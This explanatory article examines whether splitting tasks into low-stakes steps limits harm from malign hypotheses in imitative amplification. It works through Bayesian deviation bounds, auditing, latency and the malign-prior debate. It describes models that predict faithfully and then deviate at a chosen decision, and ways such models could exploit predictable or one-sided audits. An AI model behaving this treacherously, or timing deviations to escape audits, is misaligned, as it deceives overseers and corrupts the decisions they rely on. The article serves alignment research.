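# Splitting tasks into low-stakes steps to limit the harm from malign predictions in imitative amplification

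## What problem is the defence meant to solve?

Imitative amplification is a proposal for building AI systems that can answer questions too large for any one person. An AI system learns to imitate a person answering small questions, and many copies of it work together on a large one. The idea comes largely from Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, and is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend.

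A system trained to imitate a human may contain a model of that human that predicts accurately for a long time, then gives a false answer when doing so would benefit it. One possible defence is to split the work into steps so small that no single false answer matters much. Understanding why this might help requires some background on Bayesian prediction and amplification.

### Bayesian prediction

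A Bayesian predictor starts with a list of hypotheses about what produces its data. Each hypothesis has a weight, called its prior, which measures how plausible it is before any data come in. Each also gives a probability to every possible next observation. When an observation arrives, the predictor multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave the observation, then rescales the weights to sum to one. The rescaled weights are the posterior, which serves as the prior for the next observation.

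Suppose the data are the verdicts of an engineer who inspects doubtful welds and accepts or rejects them. The predictor has three hypotheses, with invented numbers:

- Hypothesis A says that the engineer is strict and rejects a doubtful weld with probability 0.9.
- Hypothesis B says that the engineer is lenient and rejects one with probability 0.3.
- Hypothesis C agrees with A about every weld the engineer has inspected so far.

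The priors are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The engineer then rejects a weld. Multiplying each prior by the likelihood of that rejection gives 0.18, 0.15 and 0.27, which sum to 0.60. Dividing by that sum gives posteriors of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.45. A second rejection would change the posteriors again.

| Hypothesis | Prior | After one rejection | After two rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (strict) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
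| B (lenient) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| C (agrees with A so far) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.54 |

B's weight falls because it gave a low probability to what happened. A and C both gain weight, but C's weight stays exactly one and a half times A's. A thousand more rejections would not change that ratio, because data can shift the relative weight of two hypotheses only if they give it different probabilities.

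### From predicting a person to imitating one

A predictor of a person turns into an imitator as soon as somebody uses its predictions in place of the person's answers. The person is then the demonstrator, and an answer that the demonstrator would not have given is a deviation. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, give this arrangement an exact form. Their hypotheses are policies, meaning rules that assign a probability to each possible action given everything that has happened up to that point. If w(π) is the prior weight of policy π, its posterior weight is

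w(π | history) ∝ w(π) × the product of π's probabilities for the demonstrator's actions,

where the product runs only over steps on which the demonstrator acted. The restriction matters. The imitator's own answers are no evidence about the demonstrator, so a false answer costs a hypothesis nothing until somebody finds out what the demonstrator would have said.

The list of policies can be infinite, provided it is countable, and the only assumption about the demonstrator is that its true policy is on the list. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a list of all programs that compute a policy, with each program's prior proportional to 2 to the power of minus its length, so each extra bit halves the prior. A list that broad very likely contains something close to the true policy, along with a great many other policies.

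Most earlier theory on imitation assumes that the learner practises in episodes and starts afresh after each one. Cohen and colleagues drop that assumption, so their learner cannot start again after a mistake. They point out that a single mistake can completely change what happens afterwards.

### Amplification, HCH and distillation

Even a perfect imitator of an engineer is only as good as the engineer. Ajeya Cotra's summary of Christiano's scheme, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, describes a tradeoff in which training methods that stick closely to human behaviour carry less risk but also limit what the system can do. To get around this limit, one can run many copies of an imitator at once, each faster than a person. A human with many imitators might then get through work that no one could do alone, as a manager does with a large staff.

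Take a city that must decide whether to approve the design of a footbridge. The question splits into three, and each of those splits again:

- Should the city approve this design?
  - Load: will the bridge carry the largest crowd likely to stand on it?
    - How heavy would that crowd be?
    - How much weight can the deck bear?
    - How much strain does the wind add?
  - Material: will the steelwork last fifty years?
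    - Does this grade of steel suit the design?
    - How fast will it rust above the river?
    - Do the welds pass?
  - Cost: can the city afford it?
    - What will construction cost?
    - What will upkeep cost?
    - How much money has the city set aside?

That makes thirteen questions. Imitators answer the nine at the bottom, other copies combine those answers into verdicts on load, material and cost, and a final copy combines the three verdicts into a recommendation. This process is called amplification. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), a human picks the subquestions one after another, the current model answers each, and the human composes the final answer. To save the human's time, they train a second model to predict how the human splits questions and combines answers, and have it do most of the splitting and combining.

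Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, with a hand-written algorithm standing in for the human. The system learned all five, at worst somewhat more slowly than a system trained directly on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, while direct training needed tens of millions of solved problems. They say themselves that these experiments don't test whether people can split up a question like the one about the bridge.

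The tree could go deeper if whoever answers the question about rust consulted further copies, who could consult copies of their own. Christiano calls the infinitely deep tree HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH", in which every question goes to the same human with the same kind of help. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, defines imitative amplification in terms of HCH. If M is the model and Amp(M) is a human answering questions with access to M, imitative amplification repeatedly trains M to imitate Amp(M). With unlimited data, model size and training time, the process would arrive at HCH.

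Distillation is the step in which M learns to imitate Amp(M). Making thirteen calls for every bridge soon becomes expensive, so the designers train a new imitator to give the tree's recommendation in one step. That imitator can then answer the bottom questions of a larger tree, and after a few rounds a single call replaces a tree that would be too expensive to run. If each round pairs one human with two copies of the latest model, and the first model contributes nothing, then the model after n rounds imitates a group of 2ⁿ − 1 people, or over a thousand after ten rounds. Distillation also creates a safety risk, because any false answer that decides the tree's output becomes training data for the next imitator.

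HCH is the standard for the imitation, so if a tree of real engineers would approve a bad bridge, a faithful imitation will approve it too, and no defence against deviations will help. Hubinger accepts that the safety of HCH depends on which humans are in it and what they are trying to do. The defence against malign predictions assumes a good HCH and aims only to keep the imitation close to it.

### How a hypothesis can be malign

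Hypothesis C has so far matched A on every weld. Suppose C also predicts with certainty that the engineer will accept the welds on the footbridge, but these welds are faulty and the engineer would reject them.

In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), Mark Xu explains why such a hypothesis would be on the list at all, using an argument he credits to Christiano. Many programs predict what a person will type next. One simulates the person and the room. Another simulates the whole universe and reads off what that person types. A third simulates some other universe, whose inhabitants have worked out that someone may be using their behaviour as a prediction, and who therefore simulate our person and broadcast the result. These inhabitants have their own goals. Accurate predictions increase their weight, which lets them influence our decisions, so they predict accurately until they reach a decision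 worth corrupting. The program doesn't need to include explicit instructions for this betrayal, because it follows from the inhabitants' goals.

Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, restate the argument step by step and reject it. They grant that the hypothesis is coherent but think it is far too complicated to get much weight, since a simpler hypothesis could produce the same data without the scheming inhabitants. A later section discusses how much weight such hypotheses might have. The defence assumes only that some hypotheses might predict well to gain influence and then give a false answer that serves their own ends. Such hypotheses are called malign, and a deviation they choose is called a captured answer.

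The footbridge example shows the effect of a captured answer. After the two rejections, A, B and C have weights of 0.36, 0.10 and 0.54. On the question about the welds, A gives "accept" a probability of 0.1, B gives it 0.7 and C gives it 1. The weighted average is about 0.65, so an imitator that gives its most probable answer reports that the welds pass. The copy that answers the question about material now has favourable answers to all three of its subquestions and concludes that the steelwork will last. Load and cost are also in order, so the copy at the top recommends approval. The answer about the welds was the only deviation in the tree. Given the same subanswers, the real engineer would have drawn the same conclusions at both higher levels.

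If the city later gets the engineer's own verdict on those welds, C's weight drops to zero, because C gave that verdict zero probability, and A's weight rises to about 0.92. C loses all its influence after controlling a single answer, but the imitator has already given that answer by then.

### The defence as an argument

The more obvious response is to look for malign hypotheses and remove them. Hubinger pairs imitative amplification with oversight of this kind, in which a human, assisted by the model, searches it for signs of deception with tools for reading its internal workings. Hubinger also concedes that a deceptive model might still manage to hide. The defence by splitting tasks does without any such search. It lets the malign hypotheses have their captured answers and tries to make those answers cheap:

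1. The imitator gives at most some fixed number K of deviations, however many questions it answers. (See "How many times can a Bayesian imitator be wrong?" for the derivation, "How heavily might malign hypotheses outweigh the true one?" for the size of K, and "Does the limit hold for neural networks?" for learners that are not Bayesian.)
2. No single deviation can do more than a small amount of harm, h. (See "When can a few bad answers be tolerated?" and "Does splitting a task make each answer harmless?")
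3. Harms add up no worse than linearly, so that several deviations together do no more harm than the sum of what each could do alone. (See "Can the final answer survive a fixed number of bad ones?")
4. Therefore the total harm is at most K × h.

If K is 1,000 and no deviation can waste more than $10,000, the malign hypotheses can waste at most $10 million in total. The city would notice that loss, but it would not be a global catastrophe.

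The first premise makes the argument appealing, because K depends on the hypotheses' starting weights and does not grow with the amount of work. If K is 100, up to a tenth of the answers could be false in a tree of a thousand questions, but at most one in 100,000 could be in a tree of ten million. If splitting a task more finely also makes each answer less important, then h falls while K stays the same, and the designers can make the total harm as small as they like. But finer splitting may not make each answer less important. In the footbridge example, one false answer at the bottom of a tree of thirteen questions was enough to get a bad design approved. Malign hypotheses also choose where to deviate, and they have no reason to choose questions that don't matter.

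A designer who doubts the second premise might let the imitator ask the demonstrator instead of answering when its hypotheses disagree. "Could the imitator ask the human on the steps that matter?" covers this option, which Cohen and colleagues build into their imitator from the start.

No single publication seems to set out all four steps. The numbered argument is a reconstruction from the work of several people, some of whom had other aims. The main sources for the first premise are the paper by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda and the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the 2021 post that announced it. In that discussion, Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched a simpler scheme that depends on ε, an upper limit on the total prior weight of the malign hypotheses, and δ, a lower limit on the prior weight of the true one. The ratio ε/δ largely determines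 how often malign hypotheses can cause trouble. For the three hypotheses about the engineer, if A is true, the ratio is 0.3/0.2, or 1.5.

The idea behind the second premise comes from Christiano's essay *low stakes alignment* (2021), which calls a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions". Christiano introduced the idea to set catastrophes aside while working on a different problem, finding a good objective to train AI systems on. The essay does not go on to propose splitting a task to make a situation low-stakes.

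The third premise has the least support. In the same 2021 discussion, Kosoy considered assuming that any non-malign hypothesis is safe to follow at any given moment. She then called this cheating, because a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each one comes from a different, harmless hypothesis.

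## How many times can a Bayesian imitator be wrong?

The first premise of the defence is that an imitator deviates from the demonstrator at most K times, however many questions it answers. The proof is short if the demonstrator is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same answer to the same question in the same circumstances. The true hypothesis must also be on the imitator's list, with some prior weight δ, and the imitator must see the demonstrator's true answer after every step. Real systems will rarely meet all these conditions. Relaxing them raises the limit, and in some cases makes it grow with the amount of work.

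### The halving argument

Under these conditions each hypothesis gives one answer to each question, and it loses all its weight the first time the demonstrator answers differently. Let W be the total weight of the hypotheses that have not yet failed, without the usual rescaling to one. The imitator takes a weighted vote among these hypotheses and gives the answer with the most total weight behind it.

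Suppose the vote goes wrong. The right answer then had no more weight behind it than the winning answer, so at most half of W was behind the right answer. When the demonstrator's answer arrives, every hypothesis that disagreed drops out, and W falls by at least half. After M errors, W is at most its starting value divided by 2ᴹ. But the true hypothesis never fails, so W can't fall below δ. Therefore

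M ≤ log₂(W/δ),

where W is the starting weight. UBC lecture notes on online learning prove the version in which all hypotheses start with equal weight, so that the limit is the base-2 logarithm of their number. A list of a million hypotheses allows at most 19 errors, whether the imitator answers a thousand questions or a billion.

Malign hypotheses can reach this limit but can't exceed it. Suppose they hold 15 units of weight, the true hypothesis holds 1, no other hypothesis is left, and ties go against the truth. To win a vote, malign hypotheses with at least half the total weight must deviate together, and they lose that weight as soon as the demonstrator's answer arrives. Their best plan is to spend as little as possible each time:

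| Vote | Malign weight before | True weight | Malign weight that deviates | Malign weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Capturing four answers uses up all 15 units. If every malign hypothesis had deviated on the first vote, they would have captured only one answer. Participants in the 2021 discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* disagreed about whether malign hypotheses could coordinate well enough to take turns like this, but the limit holds even if they coordinate perfectly.

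In general, when only malign rivals remain, the starting W is ε + δ, and the deviation limit is

K = log₂(1 + ε/δ).

Doubling the malign weight allows roughly one more deviation, so a prior ratio of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, allows about 100. An imitator that had to avoid every deviation by asking the demonstrator might need a number of queries proportional to ε/δ itself (see "Could the imitator ask the human on the steps that matter?").

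The formula leaves out hypotheses that are wrong without being malign. At the start, W is 1 and the limit is log₂(1/δ), which can be enormous. In the 2021 discussion, Christiano considered models a trillion bits long. If each bit halves the prior, the limit for such a model is a trillion errors. Cohen argued that most wrong hypotheses would fail quickly, since at least half of those with more weight than the truth would mispredict even a single paragraph of text. These early errors can happen harmlessly during ordinary training, because nobody acts on the imitator's answers yet.

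K is the right count of errors only after training has ruled out the competing honest hypotheses. Before then, honest hypotheses that have agreed so far may split evenly on an unusual question, and a small group of malign hypotheses can then decide the prediction while losing very little weight.

The argument also breaks down if every hypothesis errs sometimes, because the imitator would eventually discard them all. Hazan's textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) presents a standard remedy, the weighted majority algorithm, which can reduce a hypothesis's weight after an error instead of removing it. Suppose each error costs a hypothesis half its weight. Whenever the vote is wrong, hypotheses with at least half the total weight were wrong, so the total falls by at least a quarter. If the best hypothesis errs m times, it still has weight δ/2ᵐ. The total can't be smaller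 than that, which gives

M ≤ 2.41 × (m + log₂(W/δ)).

If log₂(W/δ) is 100, the imitator can err up to about 240 times when the best hypothesis makes no errors, and up to about 2,650 times when the best hypothesis makes 1,000. The limit will probably rise with the number of questions, because m probably will. Malign hypotheses also keep half their weight after each deviation, so the same ones can deviate again.

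### Imitators that do not take a vote

An imitator can also choose its answer at random, giving each answer a probability equal to its share of the weight. Let p be the right answer's share. The imitator then errs with probability 1 − p, which is at most −ln p, and the demonstrator's answer reduces W to pW. If W starts at 1, the product of the shares from all the steps is the final W, which is at least δ. The expected number of errors is therefore at most ln(1/δ). Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* obtains this bound as a special case of a theorem that also covers random sequences.

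For δ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰ the result is an average of 69 errors, while the vote is guaranteed to make no more than 100. Sampling also gives some influence to malign hypotheses that are too weak to win a vote. If they have a tenth of the true hypothesis's weight and all deviate together, they lose the vote, but a sampling imitator still follows them with probability 1 in 11.

The limit is far worse for an imitator that follows only the heaviest hypothesis. Poland and Hutter (2004), in *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*, give an example with N hypotheses of equal weight. The demonstrator always answers 1. The true hypothesis always predicts 1, while each of the others switches from 1 to 0 at a different step, the first of them at step one. If ties are broken in the worst way, the imitator follows the hypothesis that fails at step one, then the one that fails at step two, and so on,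 making N − 1 errors in a row. A vote among the same hypotheses errs at most once, when only two are left. If the true hypothesis has prior weight δ, an imitator that follows one hypothesis can make about 1/δ errors, while a vote makes at most log₂(1/δ). Columbia University lecture notes describe the vote as exponentially better than following one expert that has been right so far.

This matters for malign hypotheses because, if they outweigh the truth by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, there might be one very heavy hypothesis or 2¹⁰⁰ separate ones, each as heavy as the truth. An imitator that follows the heaviest hypothesis would deviate once in the first case and up to 2¹⁰⁰ times in the second. Christiano expected many separate ones. If a malign program is 100 bits shorter than the true one, there should be around 2¹⁰⁰ malign programs no longer than the true one, since one can add spare bits to the short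 program. Some of those bits could set when the program deviates.

Practical training seldom finds even the single best hypothesis exactly. In *Prediction Under Imperfect Compression*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) study a predictor that scores each hypothesis by the bits needed to describe it plus the bits needed to describe the data with its help. If the predictor always picks a hypothesis within C bits of the best score, its total squared error stays finite. The limit is proportional to 2ᶜ/δ, so ten bits of slack raise it about a thousandfold, and Li and colleagues prove that it can't be much improved in general. If the predictor only comes within some percentage of the best score, the total error can be infinite, because the score usually grows with the data, the permitted gap grows with it, and a wrong hypothesis can remain acceptable for ever. The section "Does the limit hold for neural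 networks?" discusses whether a trained network behaves more like a vote or like one hypothesis.

### Checking only some answers

There would be no point in having an imitator if the demonstrator had to answer every question. It takes less work to audit only a share r of the answers, chosen at random after the imitator has given them. The effect on the deviation limit does not seem to have been published, but it follows from the halving argument. An audit catches each deviation with probability r and halves W when it does, so audits can catch at most K deviations. The expected total number of deviations is therefore at most K/r, which is 10,000 when K = 100 and r = 1%.

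The imitator will also go on answering while somebody writes out the demonstrator's answer and updates the weights. Let the latency B be the number of answers it gives in that time. After an update, malign hypotheses can expect at most 1/r deviations before an audit catches one. They might then capture all B of the answers that follow, since they are about to lose their weight anyway. At that point W halves and the process starts again. Because W can halve at most K times, the expected total is at most

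K × (B + 1/r).

With K = 100, r = 1% and B = 1,000, this comes to 100 × 1,100, or 110,000 deviations. In this example, reducing the latency helps much more than adding audits. Ten times as many audits would lower the total only to 101,000, while cutting the latency from 1,000 answers to 100 would lower it to 20,000.

Latency is a particular problem for amplification. The nine bottom questions about the footbridge don't depend on one another, so nine copies can answer them at once, but then no copy can learn from an audit of another. A tree with ten million bottom questions, all answered at once, has a latency of about ten million, so every one of those answers could be false before the first update. The earlier figure of at most one false answer in 100,000 for a tree of that size applies to an imitator that updates after every answer.

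Designers could run the tree in batches of 1,000 questions and finish auditing each batch before starting the next. The 110,000 expected deviations would then be about 1% of the tree. But the ten million questions would take 10,000 batches run in sequence, and people would have to supply about 100,000 audited answers. Splitting a task more finely changes the number of deviations if the designers run all the new pieces in parallel.

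The audits must also be unpredictable. Suppose the city audits every hundredth answer. A malign hypothesis that predicts the pattern can match the demonstrator on those questions and deviate on the other 99 without ever losing weight. The same happens if the choice of what to audit depends on something in the question, for instance if auditors skip long questions to save time. The r in the formula is then the audit rate for long questions, which is zero, so there is no limit on the number of errors. The city should therefore choose which answers to audit after the imitator has given them, and the choice should depend on nothing the imitator can observe. An audit needs only the demonstrator's answer, not the correct one, so an engineer can audit a prediction about rust today without waiting fifty years to see whether the bridge rusts.

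### A demonstrator who does not always answer alike

An engineer who rejects a doubtful weld with probability 0.9 will sometimes accept one, so a single acceptance doesn't show that this description of the engineer is false. Cohen and colleagues point out that when the demonstrator is somewhat random, the imitator can't discard a hypothesis after one failure. It can only adjust the hypothesis's weight. The limit in this case is on the total divergence between the imitator's probabilities and the demonstrator's.

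For each possible answer, the probability that the demonstrator gives it can be divided by the probability that the imitator assigned to it. The divergence on one step is the logarithm of this ratio, averaged over the demonstrator's possible answers. Over many steps, the logarithms add up to the logarithm of a single ratio, which is the probability of the whole sequence of answers under the true hypothesis divided by its probability under the weighted average of all hypotheses. That average includes the true hypothesis with weight δ, so the ratio can't exceed 1/δ, and the expected total divergence is at most ln(1/δ).

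*Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* uses the same limit and sometimes treats the total loosely as a number of errors. For a demonstrator with some randomness this reading can mislead, because small errors add very little to the divergence. Suppose there are two possible answers and the imitator's probability for one of them is off by d. The divergence is then at least 2d², by a standard inequality that Hutter uses. A shift of 0.1 may cost only 0.02, and a shift of 0.01 only 0.0002. Malign hypotheses can therefore cause the largest total shift by moving the probabilities slightly on a great many steps. Over T steps the shifts can add up to about

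√(T × ln(1/δ) / 2).

For a million steps and δ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the total shift is about 5,900. If an engineer rejects half of all doubtful welds and an imitator rejects 49.4% of them, nobody could tell the difference from a single verdict, but the imitator would let through about 5,900 more of a million doubtful welds. Four times as many steps allow twice the total shift. The average shift per step therefore shrinks, but the total has no upper limit. A commenter in the 2021 discussion warned that probabilities can shrink towards zero and still have an infinite sum.

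Large shifts stay rare however long the imitator runs. The squares of the shifts add up to at most ln(1/δ)/2, about 35 in this example. On average, the imitator's probability can therefore be off by 0.5 or more on at most 138 steps, and by 0.1 or more on fewer than 3,500.

Small shifts also add little divergence only where the demonstrator is really undecided. Hutter proves that the total shift is less than H + √(2EH), where H is the total divergence and E is the expected number of errors made by a predictor that samples from the demonstrator's true probabilities. If the engineer gives an unusual verdict only once in a thousand welds, E is about 2,000 over a million steps, and the total shift is at most about 600 instead of 5,900. Designers therefore have a reason to ask questions that the demonstrator would nearly always answer the same way.

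### Hypotheses that predict only part of the answer

A hypothesis about a person can be partial. For example, it might predict the engineer's verdicts on welds but not on paint. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies predictors whose hypotheses give a set of possible answers to each question instead of a single answer. The predictor also gives a set, which can be wrong either by leaving out the actual answer or by including one that the true hypothesis rules out. An imitator that makes the second mistake might give an answer that the demonstrator never would.

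An example of Kosoy's shows that the halving argument fails here. Take n questions, each with possible answers 0 and 1, and n hypotheses. Hypothesis k requires the answer to question k to be 1 and allows either answer to every other question. Suppose question k comes up. If the predictor allows both answers and the answer is 1, it has made a mistake if hypothesis k is true, but no hypothesis is ruled out. If it allows only 1 and the answer is 0, it has made a mistake and only hypothesis k is ruled out. Mistakes no longer remove half the weight, and an adversary who picks the questions and answers can force n − 1 mistakes, where ordinary halving would allow log₂(n).

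Kosoy proves that, up to logarithmic factors, there are only three ways for the number of mistakes to grow with the number of rounds N:

- It stays below a constant. This happens with any finite list of hypotheses, but the constant can be almost as large as the list.
- It grows like √N. This happens if the example above has infinitely many questions and hypotheses.
- It equals N, so that the predictor can be wrong every time. This happens if the list is so rich that past answers reveal nothing about future ones.

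A very long finite list of hypotheses can behave like an infinite one in practice. For k hypotheses and two possible answers, Kosoy's results limit the number of mistakes in N rounds to the smallest of N, k and √(N × log k), up to a constant factor. With 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses and a million rounds, the square root is the smallest, at 10,000. The paper shows that the logarithmic limit depends on hypotheses that give a definite answer every time, though it is not about malign hypotheses and assumes that the true hypothesis is on the list.

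Kosoy also connects these results to apple tasting, a problem in which the learner finds out the right answer only when it answers 1. A city would face a similar problem if its engineer rechecked only the welds that the imitator rejects, because it would never learn of a bad weld that the imitator accepted. Kosoy shows that every apple-tasting problem has a matching problem with partial predictions and exactly the same limit on mistakes. That limit can also grow like √N. Random audits avoid this one-sided feedback because an audit is equally likely whichever answer the imitator gives.

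### Several rounds of distillation

Every limit so far applies to one imitator of one demonstrator. In each later round of distillation, the demonstrator is a human helped by the previous imitator. An observation that refuted a hypothesis about the old demonstrator is little evidence about the new one. A malign hypothesis may be able to predict either demonstrator, so it can enter each new list with its full prior weight, and the count of deviations restarts at zero. With K = 100, ten rounds allow 1,000 deviations if the imitator receives every true answer, or 1.1 million with the audit rate and latency used above.

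Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, objected in the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* that iterated distillation is a series of imitation problems, so the model could move further from the human with every round even if each round keeps the drift small. Kosoy replied that more rounds only lengthen the time over which the imitator has to be reliable, and that designers could compensate by making it more cautious, with limited downside. Cohen thought the limits for successive rounds should chain together but "would definitely grow".

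Simply adding up the rounds is probably too optimistic. An audit in the second round compares the new imitator with a human who relies on the first imitator's answers. If one of those answers is false, the human may repeat the mistake, and the audit will count the same false answer from the new imitator as correct. The designers also need to keep auditing the first imitator for as long as anything depends on it. If they freeze it after distillation, its remaining malign hypotheses can deviate repeatedly without losing weight.

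Kosoy also conceded that after enough rounds, the amplified system becomes too complex for any hypothesis to simulate exactly, so the true hypothesis is no longer on the list. Kosoy hoped to solve this with infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which a hypothesis is allowed to describe only the parts of the world it can model. *Ambiguous Online Learning* treats a simple version of such hypotheses, without probabilities, and even there the number of mistakes can grow like the square root of the number of questions.

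## How heavily might malign hypotheses outweigh the true one?

The deviation limit K depends on ε/δ, the ratio of malign to true prior weight. Nobody has measured this ratio. People have only debated whether a malign program that predicts a person well would be longer or shorter than an honest one. *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index on LessWrong, the forum that hosts much of the debate, lists ten posts from 2018 to 2025.

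Each extra bit halves a program's prior, so how heavily a malign program outweighs the true one depends mostly on how many bits shorter it is. This difference, called the gap, is negative if the malign program is longer. The number of malign programs matters much less than their length, since a million of them together have only about the same weight as a single one that is 20 bits shorter.

The table shows what would follow from gaps of different sizes. The last column uses the earlier example's assumptions that people audit 1% of answers and that the imitator gives 1,000 answers before each update.

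| Gap in bits | Prior ratio ε/δ | Deviation limit K | Expected deviations with audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | about 1/1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1,100 |
| 10 | about 1,000 | 10 | 11,000 |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | 100 | 110,000 |
| 10,000 | about 10³⁰¹⁰ | 10,000 | 11 million |

For gaps of ten bits or more, K is almost exactly equal to the gap. A designer who underestimates the gap by 50 bits gets the ratio wrong by a factor of about 10¹⁵, but K by only 50. The defence can therefore work despite a bad estimate, as long as the error isn't thousands of bits.

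### Why simulated reasoners might predict us well

A universal prior, or Solomonoff prior, covers every program and gives shorter ones more weight. In a 2016 blog post, Christiano argued that when somebody uses this prior to make an important decision, much of its weight may belong to simulated reasoners of the kind described above. Their programs can be short because they only have to specify some simple laws of physics and a starting state, from which the reasoners later evolve.

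In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu roughly estimates the length of a malign hypothesis written as a program that runs the Game of Life. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule, and it can produce very complicated patterns. Programmers have written it in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern that might lead to intelligent life, and 2 more for a rule about which cell to read and when. Xu puts the whole program at perhaps 16 bytes, with a range of 10 to 1,000.

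Once the inhabitants noticed how simple their physics is, they would look for the places in their universe that a short program would most likely read, and write predictions there.

The inhabitants would also concentrate on decisions worth influencing, which saves description length. An honest program has to pick out the engineer from everything in the universe, including dust clouds and the insides of stars, while the inhabitants' program only has to pick out the engineer from the decision-makers they care about. Xu guesses that one decision in a thousand is important, and that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a version of the prior that favours the inhabitants. Ignoring everything else would multiply the weight on each remaining case by 10⁹ to 10¹², a saving of 30 to 40 bits. Participants in the debate call part of this saving the anthropic update.

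The malign program is penalised too. If only one civilisation in a thousand would attempt such a thing, that adds 10 bits to the penalty. A civilisation could also decide at random whether to try. In the comments on *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Cohen's 2021 reply to the blog post, Christiano points out that trying with probability 1% adds only 7 bits.

Xu compares the 10 to 1,000 bytes needed to specify the simulated universe with the megabyte or more of information that any program must account for before it can predict an important decision. The honest program has to account for the same megabyte, so this comparison doesn't show which program is shorter. The malign program is shorter only if it saves more bits than it uses to specify its own universe, which is 80 to 8,000 bits on Xu's range. The honest program also has to specify a universe, and ours might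 not be simple.

### Bridge rules

To predict the engineer's verdict on a weld, a program that simulates a universe must also specify where in that universe the data come from and how to turn what happens there into an answer. These specifications are the hypothesis's bridge rules. For the engineer, they pick out a planet, a person and a moment, and define which movements of a pen count as "accept".

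Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, quotes a way of comparing the two programs that Wei Dai, another contributor to the debate, had suggested. Suppose both universes have the same laws of physics. Applied to the engineer, the lengths are:

- True hypothesis: laws + our starting conditions + a pointer to the engineer.
- Malign hypothesis: laws + the other universe's starting conditions + a pointer to a simulation of the engineer.

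The simulators and their computers add nothing to the second length, because they evolve from the starting conditions. Dai imagines a civilisation that runs a trillion simulations, each with about as much weight as the original. Together they would outweigh the original by a trillion to one, or about 40 bits.

Kosoy thinks bridge rules give malign hypotheses most of their advantage. In a review under Xu's post, she tells a story about a highly intelligent being that wizards summon to save their world. The being wonders why it is itself and not, say, a milkmaid. The laws of that world don't explain this, but a simulation would, since simulators have a reason to focus on whoever makes the important decisions. Kosoy considers the simulation hypothesis "astronomically" more likely than the true one from the being's point of view.

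The attack doesn't depend on the universal (Solomonoff) prior. Kosoy says it needs only a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses framed in terms of the predictor's own observations, and enough reasoning power to work out who might be simulating the predictor. David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, also considers this prior inessential. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the same problem in terms of cameras. A model that is very uncertain about how its cameras work may give weight to the hypothesis that they are simulated, and whoever runs the simulation could then change the model's predictions.

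An imitator may face the same problem. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* considers a predictor that must give the answer a person would reach after thinking for a year in a sealed room. The designers of an amplified system want something close to this from their imitators.

### The dispute over description lengths

In the 2021 discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano and Cohen disagreed about whether the intended model or a malign one would be shorter, and by how much. Christiano said that if models are a trillion bits long, it would not be surprising for the intended one to need 100 bits more than an effective malign one, a difference of one part in ten billion. Christiano would have been more surprised if the two lengths were within about a thousand bits of each other, unless a model's skills and values are very cleanly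 separated. A gap of 100 bits worried Christiano because Cohen's imitator might then have to ask the demonstrator about 2¹⁰⁰ questions.

Cohen's best guess was that the true hypothesis outweighs the malign ones. A malign model has to predict what the demonstrator would do and also determine when and how to deviate. The part that makes this prediction could be a model by itself, and it seems that this part must be shorter than the whole.

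Christiano replied that a program can be shorter than one of its parts, because a short program can generate a much longer one and then run it. If the honest model describes the engineer's brain cell by cell, a program that simulates a universe in which such an engineer evolves may be far shorter, even though it generates that long description as it runs.

Xu gives a more down-to-earth example, an invented version of Python in which programmers must type every letter of a command ten times. Text inside quotation marks is exempt, and one command runs such text as ordinary Python. For almost any task, the shortest program consists of that one command, with each letter repeated ten times, and the rest of the code in quotation marks. If the invented version had some security feature that ordinary Python lacks, the shortest programs would all bypass it.

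One could try to rescue Cohen's argument by giving the honest model the malign reasoner's method of prediction. If the inhabitants found a shorter way to describe the engineer, the honest model could use it too. Christiano thought this was the hard part. If it always worked, designers wouldn't need a further defence, since they could use the shortest model that fits the data. Cohen accepted this and said it was the most likely outcome. As a fallback, Cohen guessed that the honest model might be a little longer, with the difference in bits behaving like random noise.

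Like Christiano, Abram Demski knows of no way to prove that malign hypotheses must be longer than honest ones (*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, 2021). A model that predicts people already has to represent goals and planning, so a malign model may need no extra code for them. A short piece of added code might also be enough to make any honest hypothesis malign. If so, the shortest malign program is never much longer than the shortest honest one, which gives a minimum for the ratio. The defence needs a maximum, but this argument doesn't limit how much shorter a malign program could be.

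In a toy calculation that doesn't involve other universes, Hubinger compared two programs that both search for actions that serve a goal and differ only in the goal. The gap is the length of the honest goal minus the length of the malign one. The malign program can have almost any goal, because it behaves well during training in order to pursue that goal later, but the honest program has to spell out everything its designers want. Kosoy objected that the intended goal in her proposal was not complicated. The same may be true of an imitator, whose goal is only to predict the demonstrator, so this source of the gap could be small.

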